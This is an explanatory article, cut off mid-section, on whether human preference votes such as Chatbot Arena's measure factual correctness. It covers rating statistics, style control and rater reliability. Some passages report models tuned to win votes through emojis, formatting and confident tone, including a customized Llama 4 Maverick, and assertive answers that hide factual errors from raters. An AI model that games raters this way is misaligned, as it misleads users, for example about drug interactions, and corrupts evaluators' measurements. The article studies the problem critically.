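# Whether human preference ratings can measure factual correctness and insight, and who counts as a qualified rater

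## What a preference rating is and what would make it valid

A preference rating is a person's judgment of which of two or more answers is better, or of how good a single answer is. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer most questions in free text, and most questions have no answer key, so developers and researchers ask people which answer they prefer. They use the ratings to rank models, to help train new ones, and as the standard for the automatic judges that now do much of the marking.

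Preference ratings work well enough for a birthday poem. If the person who asked for it is pleased, there is little left to measure. They are less reliable when a question needs expert knowledge, because the person asking often cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Do people's preferences about such answers measure truth or only something that tends to accompany it, and whose preferences would measure truth better? Psychologists and examiners have worked on questions of this kind for about a century, and most of the concepts used below come from them rather than from AI research.

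### Votes, scores and rankings

Public tests of chatbots usually use pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks one or declares a tie. Arena, a free website that researchers opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, has collected millions of these comparisons. A visitor types a question, sees side-by-side answers from "Model A" and "Model B", and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote does not count towards the ranking if the visitor already knows the models' names.

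A rater can also score a single answer, typically from 1 to 5 (survey researchers call this a Likert scale), or rank several answers. A ranking is equivalent to a set of pairwise comparisons, so ranking four answers produces six comparisons.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, had raters choose between two answers instead of scoring each one, because it is hard to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard and a choice between two answers doesn't need one. Likert scores can also reverse the direction of raters' true preference, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) proved in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*. For example, a rater might use 1 for useless, 2 for usable, and higher scores for small improvements beyond that. If model X earns a 5 and a 1 and model Y earns a 3 and a 2, X has the higher average (3 against 2.5), but the rater would much rather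 have Y.

The meaning of an absolute rating such as "good" or "bad" also changes over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet during 2024 the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. People had come to expect more without changing their minds about which model was better. Choices between two answers therefore stay comparable for longer than absolute ratings do, but this is only a limited point in favour of pairs, since voters can be consistently wrong.

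### One vote, three uses

Suppose a visitor to Arena asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. Model A gives a warm, well-organized answer that the combination is safe. Model B gives a clumsier answer, warning that ibuprofen can weaken the drug's effect and strain the kidneys, and suggesting that the visitor ask a pharmacist. The visitor does not know that B is right and votes for A.

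The vote goes into a leaderboard. Arena converts votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for paired comparisons. The method gives each AI model one number and chooses the numbers that make the recorded wins and losses as probable as possible. On the Elo scale, which chess players know from their own ratings, the predicted share of votes for A over B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

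where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56. A should then win 1/1.56, or about 64%, of the votes, with a tie counting as half a win for each side. A lead of 200 points means about 76%.

Leads at the top are far smaller than that. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A 7-point lead corresponds to winning 51 votes in 100. The leader should win about 55 votes in 100 against the fifteenth-placed model, which had 1,493 points. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small and very cheap model with 1,305 points, should win about 22 votes in 100 against the leader.

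Elo and Bradley-Terry share this formula but calculate ratings differently. Chess federations update a player's Elo rating after every game, so recent games count more, which suits players who improve or decline. Arena also began with Elo. It switched in December 2023 to Bradley-Terry, which ignores the order of votes, because most AI models do not change after release and the site has a record of every vote. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group that then ran the site, reports more stable ratings and more precise margins of error from the switch.

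The formula contains only two ratings, which depend on which models met and which one won, not on whether their answers were true. Chen and colleagues used a log of about 1.8 million votes that LMSYS published so that outsiders could reproduce the leaderboard. Anyone can recompute the ranking from that log, even though it contains no questions or answers. Model A gains as much from its false answer about ibuprofen as it would have gained from a true one. A model that was always wrong but won 64% of its votes against a model that was always right would be rated 100 points higher. Arena's statisticians add terms to the formula to correct for style, but they could not add one for correctness without knowing which answers were correct in each vote.

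The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change them. A model can therefore rank first on the leaderboard even if every model on it is poor.

The ranking will still reflect correctness if voters tend to recognise correct answers and prefer them. If they do not, no statistical analysis of their votes can make up for it.

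The same vote can also help to train a model. Arena's *How It Works* says that it passes some visitors' feedback to developers "to help them build better models". LMSYS (2024) promised to publish 20% of the votes periodically, with the questions and answers, and to give model makers early access to data on their own models. A developer can use such data to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a score. In the standard method, the probability that a voter picks answer A over answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. This is Bradley-Terry again, applied to single answers instead of whole AI models. Training adjusts the scores to fit the votes as closely as possible. The developer then trains a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A taste that thousands of voters share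 therefore affects the chatbot's answers, though a single vote for false reassurance about ibuprofen hardly does.

Researchers also commonly check reward models against votes. *DualEval* (2026) tests two reward models on Arena questions and defines accuracy as the share of pairs with a clear winner in which the reward model favoured the same answer as the voter. Accuracy ranged from 57% for a public model on coding questions to 88% for a proprietary one on mathematics. *CHARM* (2025) assumes that an ideal reward model's scores would correlate strongly with Arena's ratings, and treats unjustifiably high scores for particular models as a bias to remove. By this standard, a reward model that detected errors voters had missed could appear faulty.

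The third use of the vote is as a standard for LLM judges, which are language models that rate answers in place of people. They came into use because human ratings are so expensive, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). It reprints the instructions for the judge in MT-Bench, an early chatbot test. The judge is told to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, ignore the length and order of the answers, and finish with a verdict for one side or a tie. Researchers usually test such a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's.

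Chiang and colleagues made that comparison for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and it matched Arena's voters on 75.6% of pairs. They also had Berkeley graduate students, whom they call experts, judge the same pairs after checking claims with a search engine, which took three to five minutes a pair. These checkers agreed with the voters on 73% to 83% of pairs and with each other on 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. They read the figures as support for the votes, which seems fair for a general ranking. The figures are weaker support for using the votes to measure factual correctness, because the disagreements include pairs in which voters missed a falsehood, and a judge that matched the voters perfectly would repeat those errors.

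### Who does the rating

Arena's raters are volunteers. In 2024, when Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, Chiang and colleagues expected most of the raters to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. Arena now describes a wider mix that includes students, developers and everyday users. They are not a sample drawn from any defined population, and *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that the data reflect people's decisions both to use the site and to vote. Volunteers do have an advantage over other raters, because they ask their own questions and so know what they wanted from the answers.

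Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay through marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, rate answers to questions that somebody else wrote. Their working conditions affect their ratings. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measuring agreement between raters, reviews evidence that a flat fee per item rewards speed over care and that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments. Haste can even raise agreement, since people in a hurry may all judge by the same obvious feature.

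Researchers also recruit specialists, such as doctors, lawyers and programmers, for their professional expertise. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience to assess legal documents. They valued the time of lawyers found through a data company at $125 an hour and that of lawyers at large firms at $1,000 an hour. At these rates, a project collects ratings by the thousand, while Arena's unpaid volunteers have supplied more than nine million.

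Volunteers and crowdworkers are generalist raters because nobody chose them for their knowledge of the subject. A domain expert has training or experience in the subject of the question. Whether a rater is a generalist or an expert therefore depends on the question, so a cardiologist who votes on an answer about tax law is a generalist for that vote.

### Reliability: whether raters agree

To judge whether a rating is good, one must first say what quality it is meant to capture, which measurement specialists call the construct. In slides for a 2024 conference, Arena's founders, Chiang and colleagues, named "human satisfaction" as the ultimate metric. The vote on ibuprofen is a good measurement of that construct, because the visitor was satisfied. But the leaderboard can mislead people who read it as a ranking by correctness.

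Four other constructs matter when the question calls for expertise. Accuracy is the share of an answer's claims that are true, with serious errors weighted more heavily. Breadth is the share of necessary points that the answer covers. Fluency is how smoothly and clearly the answer reads, whether or not it is true. An insight is a true and important point that would be new to a well-informed reader. A vote combines whatever the voter noticed about these into one choice.

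Validity is how well a rating measures what people take it to measure. Reliability is how consistent ratings are when they are repeated or made by different people. Reliability is much easier to establish because it can be calculated from the ratings alone, usually with one of four statistics. James gives their formulas and describes their uses.

| Measure | Formula | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
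| Percentage agreement | P_o = items with matching ratings / all items | 80% means the same verdict on four items in five, some of it by luck |
| Cohen's kappa (two raters, categories) | (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_e is the agreement to expect by chance | 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and below 0 is systematic disagreement |
| Krippendorff's alpha (any number of raters, gaps allowed) | 1 − D_o/D_e, observed disagreement over the disagreement to expect by chance | As for kappa, but on a 1-to-5 scale a near miss can count for less than a wide one |
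| Intraclass correlation (numerical scores) | variance between items / total variance | The share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than from raters and noise; researchers often take 0.75 or more as strong |

Correcting for chance can change an agreement score considerably. Say two raters agree on 80 of 100 pairs. If each picks model X half the time, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.60. If each picks model X 80% of the time, chance would produce 68% agreement, and kappa falls to 0.38 for the same raw agreement. Chance-corrected scores can also be negative in practice. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares the scores of the language model Gemma-3 with those of experts on 1,600 news summaries. Alpha was 0.65 for whether a summary was consistent with its source and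 −0.38 for fluency, which means the model and the experts disagreed about fluency more than they would have if they had scored at random.

An ordinary Arena vote has no figure for agreement between raters, because only one visitor judges each pair of answers to their own question. Measuring agreement requires having another rater judge the same pair, as Chiang and colleagues did.

When single raters are unreliable, the standard remedy is to average several. Picture each score as the sum of a part that all raters share and an error of the rater's own. Averaging over k raters leaves the shared part alone and, if the errors are independent, divides their variance by k. From this follows the Spearman-Brown formula,

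R_k = kR_1 / (1 + (k − 1)R_1)

where R_1 is the reliability of one rater and R_k that of the average of k raters. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, gives a real case, in which crowdworkers scored the coherence of summaries with a single-rater reliability of 0.49. For five raters the formula gives 5 × 0.49 = 2.45 over 1 + 4 × 0.49 = 2.96, which is 0.83. Five mediocre raters make a respectable panel.

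The gain in reliability matters because it raises the highest correlation one can expect between a panel's average and any outside quantity, including correctness. This maximum is the square root of the panel's reliability. It is 0.70 for the single crowdworker and 0.91 for the panel of five, though the actual correlation with correctness may be lower.

### Why a reliable panel can measure the wrong thing

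Suppose five people without medical training score a hundred answers about drug combinations for correctness, from 1 to 5. They cannot check the pharmacology, and without quite noticing, they each give high scores to answers that are well organized and confident. These qualities are easy to see, so the raters agree well, and the reliability of their average score is 0.83. If the well-organized, confident answers in this set are right exactly as often as the others, the correlation between the panel's scores and correctness is zero. Using fifty such raters instead of five would raise the reliability to 0.98, but the correlation would still be zero.

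This happens because the Spearman-Brown formula relies on averaging, which removes what raters do not share and preserves what they do, including these raters' shared mistake. None of the four statistics in the table can distinguish raters who agree because they are right from raters who agree because they make the same error. Real panels can also be reliable and still disagree with each other. Narayanan's five crowdworkers gave reliable scores that had almost no correlation with those of three experts on the same summaries, though this does not show which panel was right.

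Low agreement among raters may come from carelessness or vague instructions, but James stresses that it can also reflect a question on which informed people disagree. Agreement statistics alone, whether high or low, cannot establish that ratings are valid. Testing validity requires comparing the ratings with something that does not come from the raters.

### Three tests of validity

The most direct comparison is with known right answers. The experimenter pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one to the same question and counts how often raters choose the correct one. Guessing would give 50%, and with a hundred pairs anything from about 40% to 60% is compatible with guessing. A result well below that range would suggest that some feature of the incorrect answers led raters to choose them. Firms that employ raters run a small version of this test when they mix in gold items, questions with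 a known right rating, to catch people who are not paying attention. The ibuprofen question would work because pharmacologists have settled it. But people need ratings most for questions without settled answers, and raters who do well on textbook questions may do worse on these.

Later outcomes can help answer some of those questions. An experimenter can collect ratings first, then check whether the preferred answers more often turned out to be forecasts that came true, programs that ran, or diagnoses that a biopsy confirmed. But outcomes have many causes. Yang and colleagues considered this test for legal briefs and rejected it because a strong brief can lose if the facts or the judge's leanings are against it, and a weak one can win if the law is plainly on its side. Ratings could therefore predict verdicts by tracking the strength of the case rather than the quality of the brief, or fail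 to predict them and still be sound. Comparing several answers to the same problem, over many problems, removes some of this noise, but it takes time, and the models under test may be out of date before the outcomes are known.

The remaining approach is to create the difference in quality deliberately. An experimenter who takes a good answer and makes it worse knows which version is better without asking any rater. Yang and colleagues did something similar when they instructed one AI model to write legal documents at three levels of quality, then checked whether lawyers' ratings matched the intended order. The risk is that changing one quality also changes another. Their better documents were also longer, so a lawyer who simply favoured length would have appeared to recognise quality.

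A cleaner design changes one thing at a time. If researchers reverse the advice in one sentence of the ibuprofen answer and leave every other word in place, any drop in the rating is a response to accuracy. If they replace a necessary warning with harmless filler of the same length, they test whether the rating responds to breadth. They can also polish the prose without changing any claim. A rating of accuracy should then stay the same, and if it rises, the raters were responding at least partly to fluency.

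## Fluency and confidence: what ratings reward besides truth

An answer can be fluent, confident, neatly formatted and wrong. Confidence, which some researchers call assertiveness, is how sure the writer sounds, and formatting is layout such as headings, bold type and bullet points. Someone could change any of the three in the answer about ibuprofen and lisinopril without changing its advice. "The two drugs are safe together" and "I'm not certain, but I think the two drugs are safe together" contain the same mistake, although the second gives the reader a reason to check.

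Raters treat formatting and tone as signs of accuracy because they are easy to notice. A reader sees bold headings at once and recognizes a hesitant tone within a sentence or two, but checking the claims takes minutes, as it did for the Berkeley students who judged Arena answers.

Treating confidence as a sign of correctness is often reasonable, since people who know a subject tend to sound surer about it. Suppose half the answers in a set are right, and 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones sound confident. If a rater believes every confident answer, two-thirds of the answers they believe will be right (0.8/1.2). If a developer then trains the model to sound confident about everything, that share will fall to half, and the rater will have no way of noticing the change.

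### What goes into an overall score

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much raters' overall scores depend on truth rather than other things. They used models that are now obsolete, so those models' error rates do not apply to today's chatbots, but the raters' habits may.

They gave models three kinds of task: summarizing a news article, writing a product description and answering a how-to question. Four models, together with human-written reference texts, supplied 900 answers. The raters were crowdworkers, all native English speakers with a perfect approval record on earlier tasks. One group scored each answer from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error:

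- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting beyond a chatbot's role, for example by offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misstating information given in the request
- self-contradiction

Hosking and colleagues then used Lasso regression to predict the first group's scores from the second group's error marks. The model starts from a baseline score and subtracts a fixed weight for each type of error present. Lasso sets a weight to zero when that type of error adds little to the prediction. Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. The four types with zero weight each occurred in fewer than 1% of answers, so the result does not mean that raters tolerate harmful content or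 bad grammar.

A low weight for factual errors could mean that raters noticed false claims and forgave them, or that they never noticed. A regression also underestimates how much an error matters when the marks for that error are noisy. The marks came from crowdworkers, who agreed less about factual errors than about anything else they marked (0.64 on a chance-corrected scale, against 0.94 for refusals). Some of the gap between refusals and factual errors may therefore reflect how hard factual errors are to find.

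The same experiment included an attention check. In some pairs, one answer was a "distractor", which the model had written in response to a different request. Raters scored the distractor lower more than 97% of the time, so they were evidently reading. A distractor's facts may be correct even though they are irrelevant, and the instructions told raters not to count correct but irrelevant information as a factual error. Raters still marked distractors as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions, though not more repetition or worse formatting.

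Psychologists call it a halo effect when a rater's overall impression of an answer affects how they judge each of its qualities. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters decided early that an answer was bad and then expected to find errors in it. An accuracy question on a rating form may therefore partly measure the rater's overall impression instead of the answer's accuracy.

In *Style Over Substance* (2025, first released in 2023), raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. The paper proposed rating each quality separately. This improved the ratings of LLM judges, particularly on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowdworkers.

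Instructions have some influence on ratings. Hosking and colleagues also asked the people who had marked errors for an overall score, and those scores followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the error list. Arena voters, who get no guidance, are more like the second group.

### How tone affects the errors raters find

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers by adding a hidden instruction to the request. It told the model to write cautiously and uncertainly, authoritatively and persuasively, in simple words as if to a child, or in technical language as an expert would. A fifth set of answers had no added instruction. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the quality of the resulting 1,500 answers, marked their errors, and rated how assertive and complex they were.

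Changing a model's tone might also change how many errors it actually makes. To estimate the true rates, the three authors carefully checked 300 answers for each kind of error themselves. They rightly put "expert" in quotation marks when describing these annotations, because they specialized in language models rather than the subjects of the answers, and they knew what the experiment was meant to test. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found an error. It leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction had raised from 3.5% of answers to 24%.

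| Instruction to the model | Factual error: crowdworkers | Factual error: authors | Misstated request: crowdworkers | Misstated request: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers reported factual errors in three times as many cautious answers as authoritative ones, but the researchers found errors in only half as many cautious answers as authoritative ones. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers to judge accuracy would have chosen the authoritative version, which was less accurate.

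Crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Yet they earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical pair took less than three minutes. That included reading both answers and looking for seven kinds of error in each.

The authors' own figures are rough. If they spread their 300 answers evenly over the five sets, each set had about sixty, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is about seven answers. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% for authoritative answers is much too large to be due to chance. Technical language had no such effect. Crowdworkers found about as many factual errors in the simple answers as in the technical ones (5.1% and 4.4%), although the authors found more in the simple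 ones (25.0% against 18.6%).

Across answers, ratings of overall quality correlated at 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness and at 0.53 with ratings of complexity. The first figure means that differences in assertiveness could account for just under half the variation in quality scores (0.68² is 0.46). Hosking and colleagues note that the influence could run either way, because a good answer may come across as more assertive. The form's wording probably also raised the assertiveness correlation, since raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and calling an answer persuasive is already a kind of praise. The manipulation is better evidence than the correlation, and it also suggests that assertiveness affects quality ratings. The authoritative instruction raised quality scores slightly, and the cautious one produced the lowest scores of all.

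If raters reward confidence, training on their ratings should produce more confident models. Hosking and colleagues found some evidence of this, which they call preliminary because the models they compared also differed in other ways. Llama 2, which Meta trained against a reward model, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking's coauthors Blunsom and Bartolo worked for Cohere.

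### Style control and sentiment control

Arena's statisticians have tried to separate the effect of style from the rest of a vote. LMSYS introduced their method, style control, in August 2024, and Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how it works. Style control adds to the Bradley-Terry formula a term for each of four differences between the two answers:

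P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Here β_A and β_B are the models' ratings, on a different scale from Elo. The z terms are the differences in length, headings, bold type and lists. Each style coefficient γ measures how strongly the corresponding difference is associated with winning. The calculation fits the ratings and coefficients to the votes together.

Each z is the difference between the two answers' values for a style feature, divided by the sum of those values. If A has six headings and B has two, z is 4/8, or 0.5. Suppose the coefficient for headings is 0.4. The headings then add 0.2 to A's side, and if the two models have equal ratings and the answers are otherwise alike in style, A should win 55% of the votes. If the coefficient were zero, headings would not change the prediction once the other terms were in the formula.

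With these terms included, a model's rating estimates how often it would win if its answers matched its opponents' in style. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) had already used a regression to estimate what LLM judges would prefer if both answers were equally long.

After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest coefficient, and formatting mattered less.

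Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to the number of emojis and the emotional tone of an answer. They had a Google model sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. The instructions defined neutral as "Calm, factual, straightforward, objective, minimal emotion", a tone many people would want from a pharmacist. Arena reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

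Other leaderboards have adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes controls for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

These corrections add no evidence about truth. Suppose model X is always right and model Y is always wrong, but voters cannot tell the difference. Y wins 60% of the votes because it tends to use more headings. Style control would attribute Y's lead to its headings and rate the models equally. That is an improvement, but no further adjustment for style could put X ahead.

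The corrections also cover only the features that someone has thought to count. Neither list includes how certain an answer sounds, which led Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers to miss errors. Certainty is different from cheerfulness, since the false sentence about ibuprofen could be neutral in tone and still sound sure. Any advantage that models gain from sounding certain therefore remains in their ratings, except where certainty correlates with a listed feature.

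Style control can also remove credit for an answer's content. An answer with five necessary warnings may set them out as a list, and the regression may then attribute votes to the list format when people were voting for the warnings. Li and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, giving the example of a worked explanation, which makes an answer both longer and better. Because the votes come from ordinary use rather than an experiment, the regression cannot fully separate the two effects. The researchers planned randomized trials to address this. Showing some visitors an answer with its formatting and others the same answer without it would isolate the effect of formatting.

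### A model tuned to win votes

In April 2025 a version of Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled because the publicly available Maverick seemed weaker than models ranked below it. The version on the leaderboard was a different model, which the site's operators described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on a blog. They said that Meta should have made this clearer. They also released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for public review, added the publicly available version to the site and tightened their rules.

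The customized version was chatty and fond of emojis. In an example from Surge AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data, someone asked the model for the time and it replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis, without answering the question. When Arena later controlled for sentiment and emojis, this version and xAI's Grok 3 fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

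The episode shows that a developer can gain many places by training for voters' tastes. It doesn't show that the customized model's answers were less accurate than its rivals', since nobody had to check accuracy to compile the ranking. Private testing before release makes this kind of training easier. Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* discusses "The Leaderboard Illusion", a paper from the same month, which objected that large developers could test several private versions on the site and publish only the best-performing one. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes how much this adds to a score. Even if picking the best of several versions adds little by chance, private testing lets a developer find out which style voters like.

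### Citations and claims in newer models

When chatbots search the web, their citations give voters another visible sign of reliability. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes on these chatbots between March and May 2025. They added the number of citations to the Bradley-Terry formula, in the same way as style control, and found a coefficient of 0.209. If two models are equally good, a one-unit advantage on the scaled citation measure would correspond to winning about 55% of the votes.

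They then examined about 800 conversations more closely. A language model split each answer into claims, read the web page cited for each one, and judged whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. Voters apparently rewarded citations without checking whether they supported the claims.

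This finding concerns evidence rather than truth, since a claim with an irrelevant citation may still be correct. It is also only a correlation. Answers with many citations may simply contain more information, which voters may have wanted. After allowing for the number of citations, Miroyan and colleagues found that answers citing Wikipedia tended to lose votes (−0.071), while those citing technical sites such as Stack Overflow tended to win them (0.073). They suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or out of date for news.

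*Search Arena* also reports a more encouraging experiment, which entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary chat arena with and without web search, and switched off citations so that they could not sway voters. Over 544 comparisons, voters had no significant preference overall, but on questions that asked for a fact they preferred the version with search (p = 0.012, meaning that a difference this large would be rare if they had no real preference). Miroyan and colleagues attribute this to the precise figures, dates and names in its answers. Such details can impress people even when they are wrong, but searching tends to make them right, so votes on simple factual questions probably carry some information about accuracy.

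The largest recent comparison is Arena's own July 2026 post, *Factuality in the Arena*. It extracted more than two million claims from about 170,000 comparisons, keeping only claims that a web search could settle. AI agents searched for evidence and estimated the probability that each claim was true. The answer with the higher average probability won on factuality, and a Bradley-Terry calculation turned these wins into a second rating for each model.

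About 87% of the checked claims in ordinary chat were true. Models that people liked better were only slightly more factual, and Arena calls the preference and factuality ratings "largely orthogonal". Most of the top models by votes lost points when factuality counted for more. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply, while OpenAI's models rose or stayed level.

These ratings also have weaknesses. The checkers are AI systems, though Arena adjusted their estimates against a set of verified claims. Averaging over claims gives a wrong date the same weight as a wrong dose. A model can also score well by claiming little, and a refusal counts as perfectly factual, which would weaken the link with votes even if voters were good at spotting errors. The comparison uses models' overall ratings, so it does not show how often voters picked the more accurate of two answers. The results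 from Arena and from Miroyan and colleagues suggest that votes for newer models still reward things besides truth. But neither group varied the tone of an answer while keeping its facts the same, so the results do not measure how well a confident tone still hides errors.

### The dispute between Surge AI and Arena

Surge AI harshly criticized Arena's votes in an essay shared on Hacker News in January 2026 under the title "LMArena is a cancer on AI". The essay describes voters as random internet users who skim two answers for two seconds and click on their favourite. It argues that they are unpaid and that nobody removes those who repeatedly fall for false claims, so models win with long, heavily formatted answers full of emojis.

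Surge AI re-judged 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. In another, the winning answer said that Dorothy speaks a line from *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, but she says it when she arrives in Oz. A voter without expertise could have caught the first error with a calculator and the second by watching the film.

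The 52% disagreement rate is harder to interpret than the examples. Two people choosing at random between A and B would disagree half the time, so if Surge AI counted only votes with a winner, its judges agreed with the voters about as often as they would by chance. If it also counted ties and "both are bad", random choices would disagree more often, up to 75% of the time if all four options were equally common, and 52% could reflect some real agreement. Surge AI does not say whether it counted those votes, how it chose the 500 votes, or whether its judges knew the voters' choices.

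Other checks have found more agreement. Three expert annotators working with Miroyan and colleagues agreed with voters on 68% of 100 comparisons, excluding ties, and the Berkeley students had agreed with voters even more often. Some disagreement is also legitimate, because voters are judging answers to their own questions. A commenter in the jumploops thread pointed out that Arena asks visitors which answer "best fits your needs". Voters' needs can justify different choices about which recipe sounds nicer, but an answer that gives the wrong cake pan size doesn't meet anyone's needs.

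Both companies have money at stake. Surge AI sells an alternative to volunteer votes. It provides data and evaluation to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, according to the Unsupervised Learning podcast episode *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025). In the episode, Surge's founder called optimizing for the leaderboard "basically optimizing for clickbait". Arena's income from paid evaluations had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

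Arena's general defence is that its questions come from real people and keep changing. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has promoted it as constantly fresh and immune to overfitting, according to the notes to the Latent Space interview *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*. New questions make it difficult for a model to overfit, which here means learning the answers to a particular test. They offer less protection against a model like the customized Maverick, because emojis and enthusiasm can win votes whatever the question is.

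Arena's July 2026 post comes closest to answering Surge AI's charge about accuracy. In it, Arena argues that rewarding style is not a mistake, because communicating well is part of a chatbot's job. It also accepts that a stylish answer may hide errors and that votes may not always reflect factuality. Arena thus concedes much of Surge AI's case against using votes to measure truth, but not that the votes are worthless. Earlier that year, it had begun testing a button that lets visitors check an answer's claims (Arena, 2026).

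The result is an optional version of the leaderboard that weights factuality at 25% and votes at 75%. Unlike style control, this version uses evidence that did not come from voters. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defends the low weight with an example. One answer is full of information, 90% of it true, and another contains very little, all of it true. Arena expects people to prefer the second only when the stakes are extremely high. That may well be right for most questions visitors ask, but the leaderboard applies the same 25% weight to high-stakes questions, such as those about drug interactions.

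## Breadth and length: whether a rater can see what is missing

Arena's two imaginary answers, a full one that is 90% true and a sparse one that is entirely true, differ in both accuracy and breadth. Researchers can measure these separately with precision and recall, two fractions from the study of search engines. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true, and it is the simplest measure of accuracy because it counts every error equally. Recall measures breadth as the share of the necessary points that the answer covers.

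### A worked example

Suppose someone who has just started taking lisinopril asks what they should know about it, and a pharmacist lists 20 points that a good answer needs. Answer A makes 10 claims, all true and all on the list. Answer B makes 30 claims, of which 24 are true, and covers 16 of the 20 points.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10/10 = 1.0 | 10/20 = 0.5 | 0.67 |
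| Answer B | 24/30 = 0.8 | 16/20 = 0.8 | 0.80 |

The last column combines precision (P) and recall (R) into their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. An answer with only one claim, both true and necessary, would have a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.05. The ordinary average of these is 0.53, but F1 is only 0.10. A model therefore can't get a good F1 by making very few claims, as it can when a test counts only the share of claims that are true.

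B is the better answer by F1. But suppose one of B's six false claims is that a potassium-based salt substitute is a good way to cut sodium. Lisinopril makes the body hold on to potassium, and too much potassium can disturb the heartbeat. If A includes all the serious warnings and leaves out only minor points, such as how to store the tablets, A is the better answer to give a patient.

We could reflect this by counting the salt claim as several errors, but it would have to count as more than 13 before B's F1 fell below A's. We could also use a version of the formula that treats precision as twice as important as recall, which gives A 0.83 and B 0.80. The ranking of the two answers depends on how bad an error is compared with an omission. A voter who picks between A and B makes the same trade-off, usually without knowing what B got wrong or what A left out.

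### Why omissions are harder to see than errors

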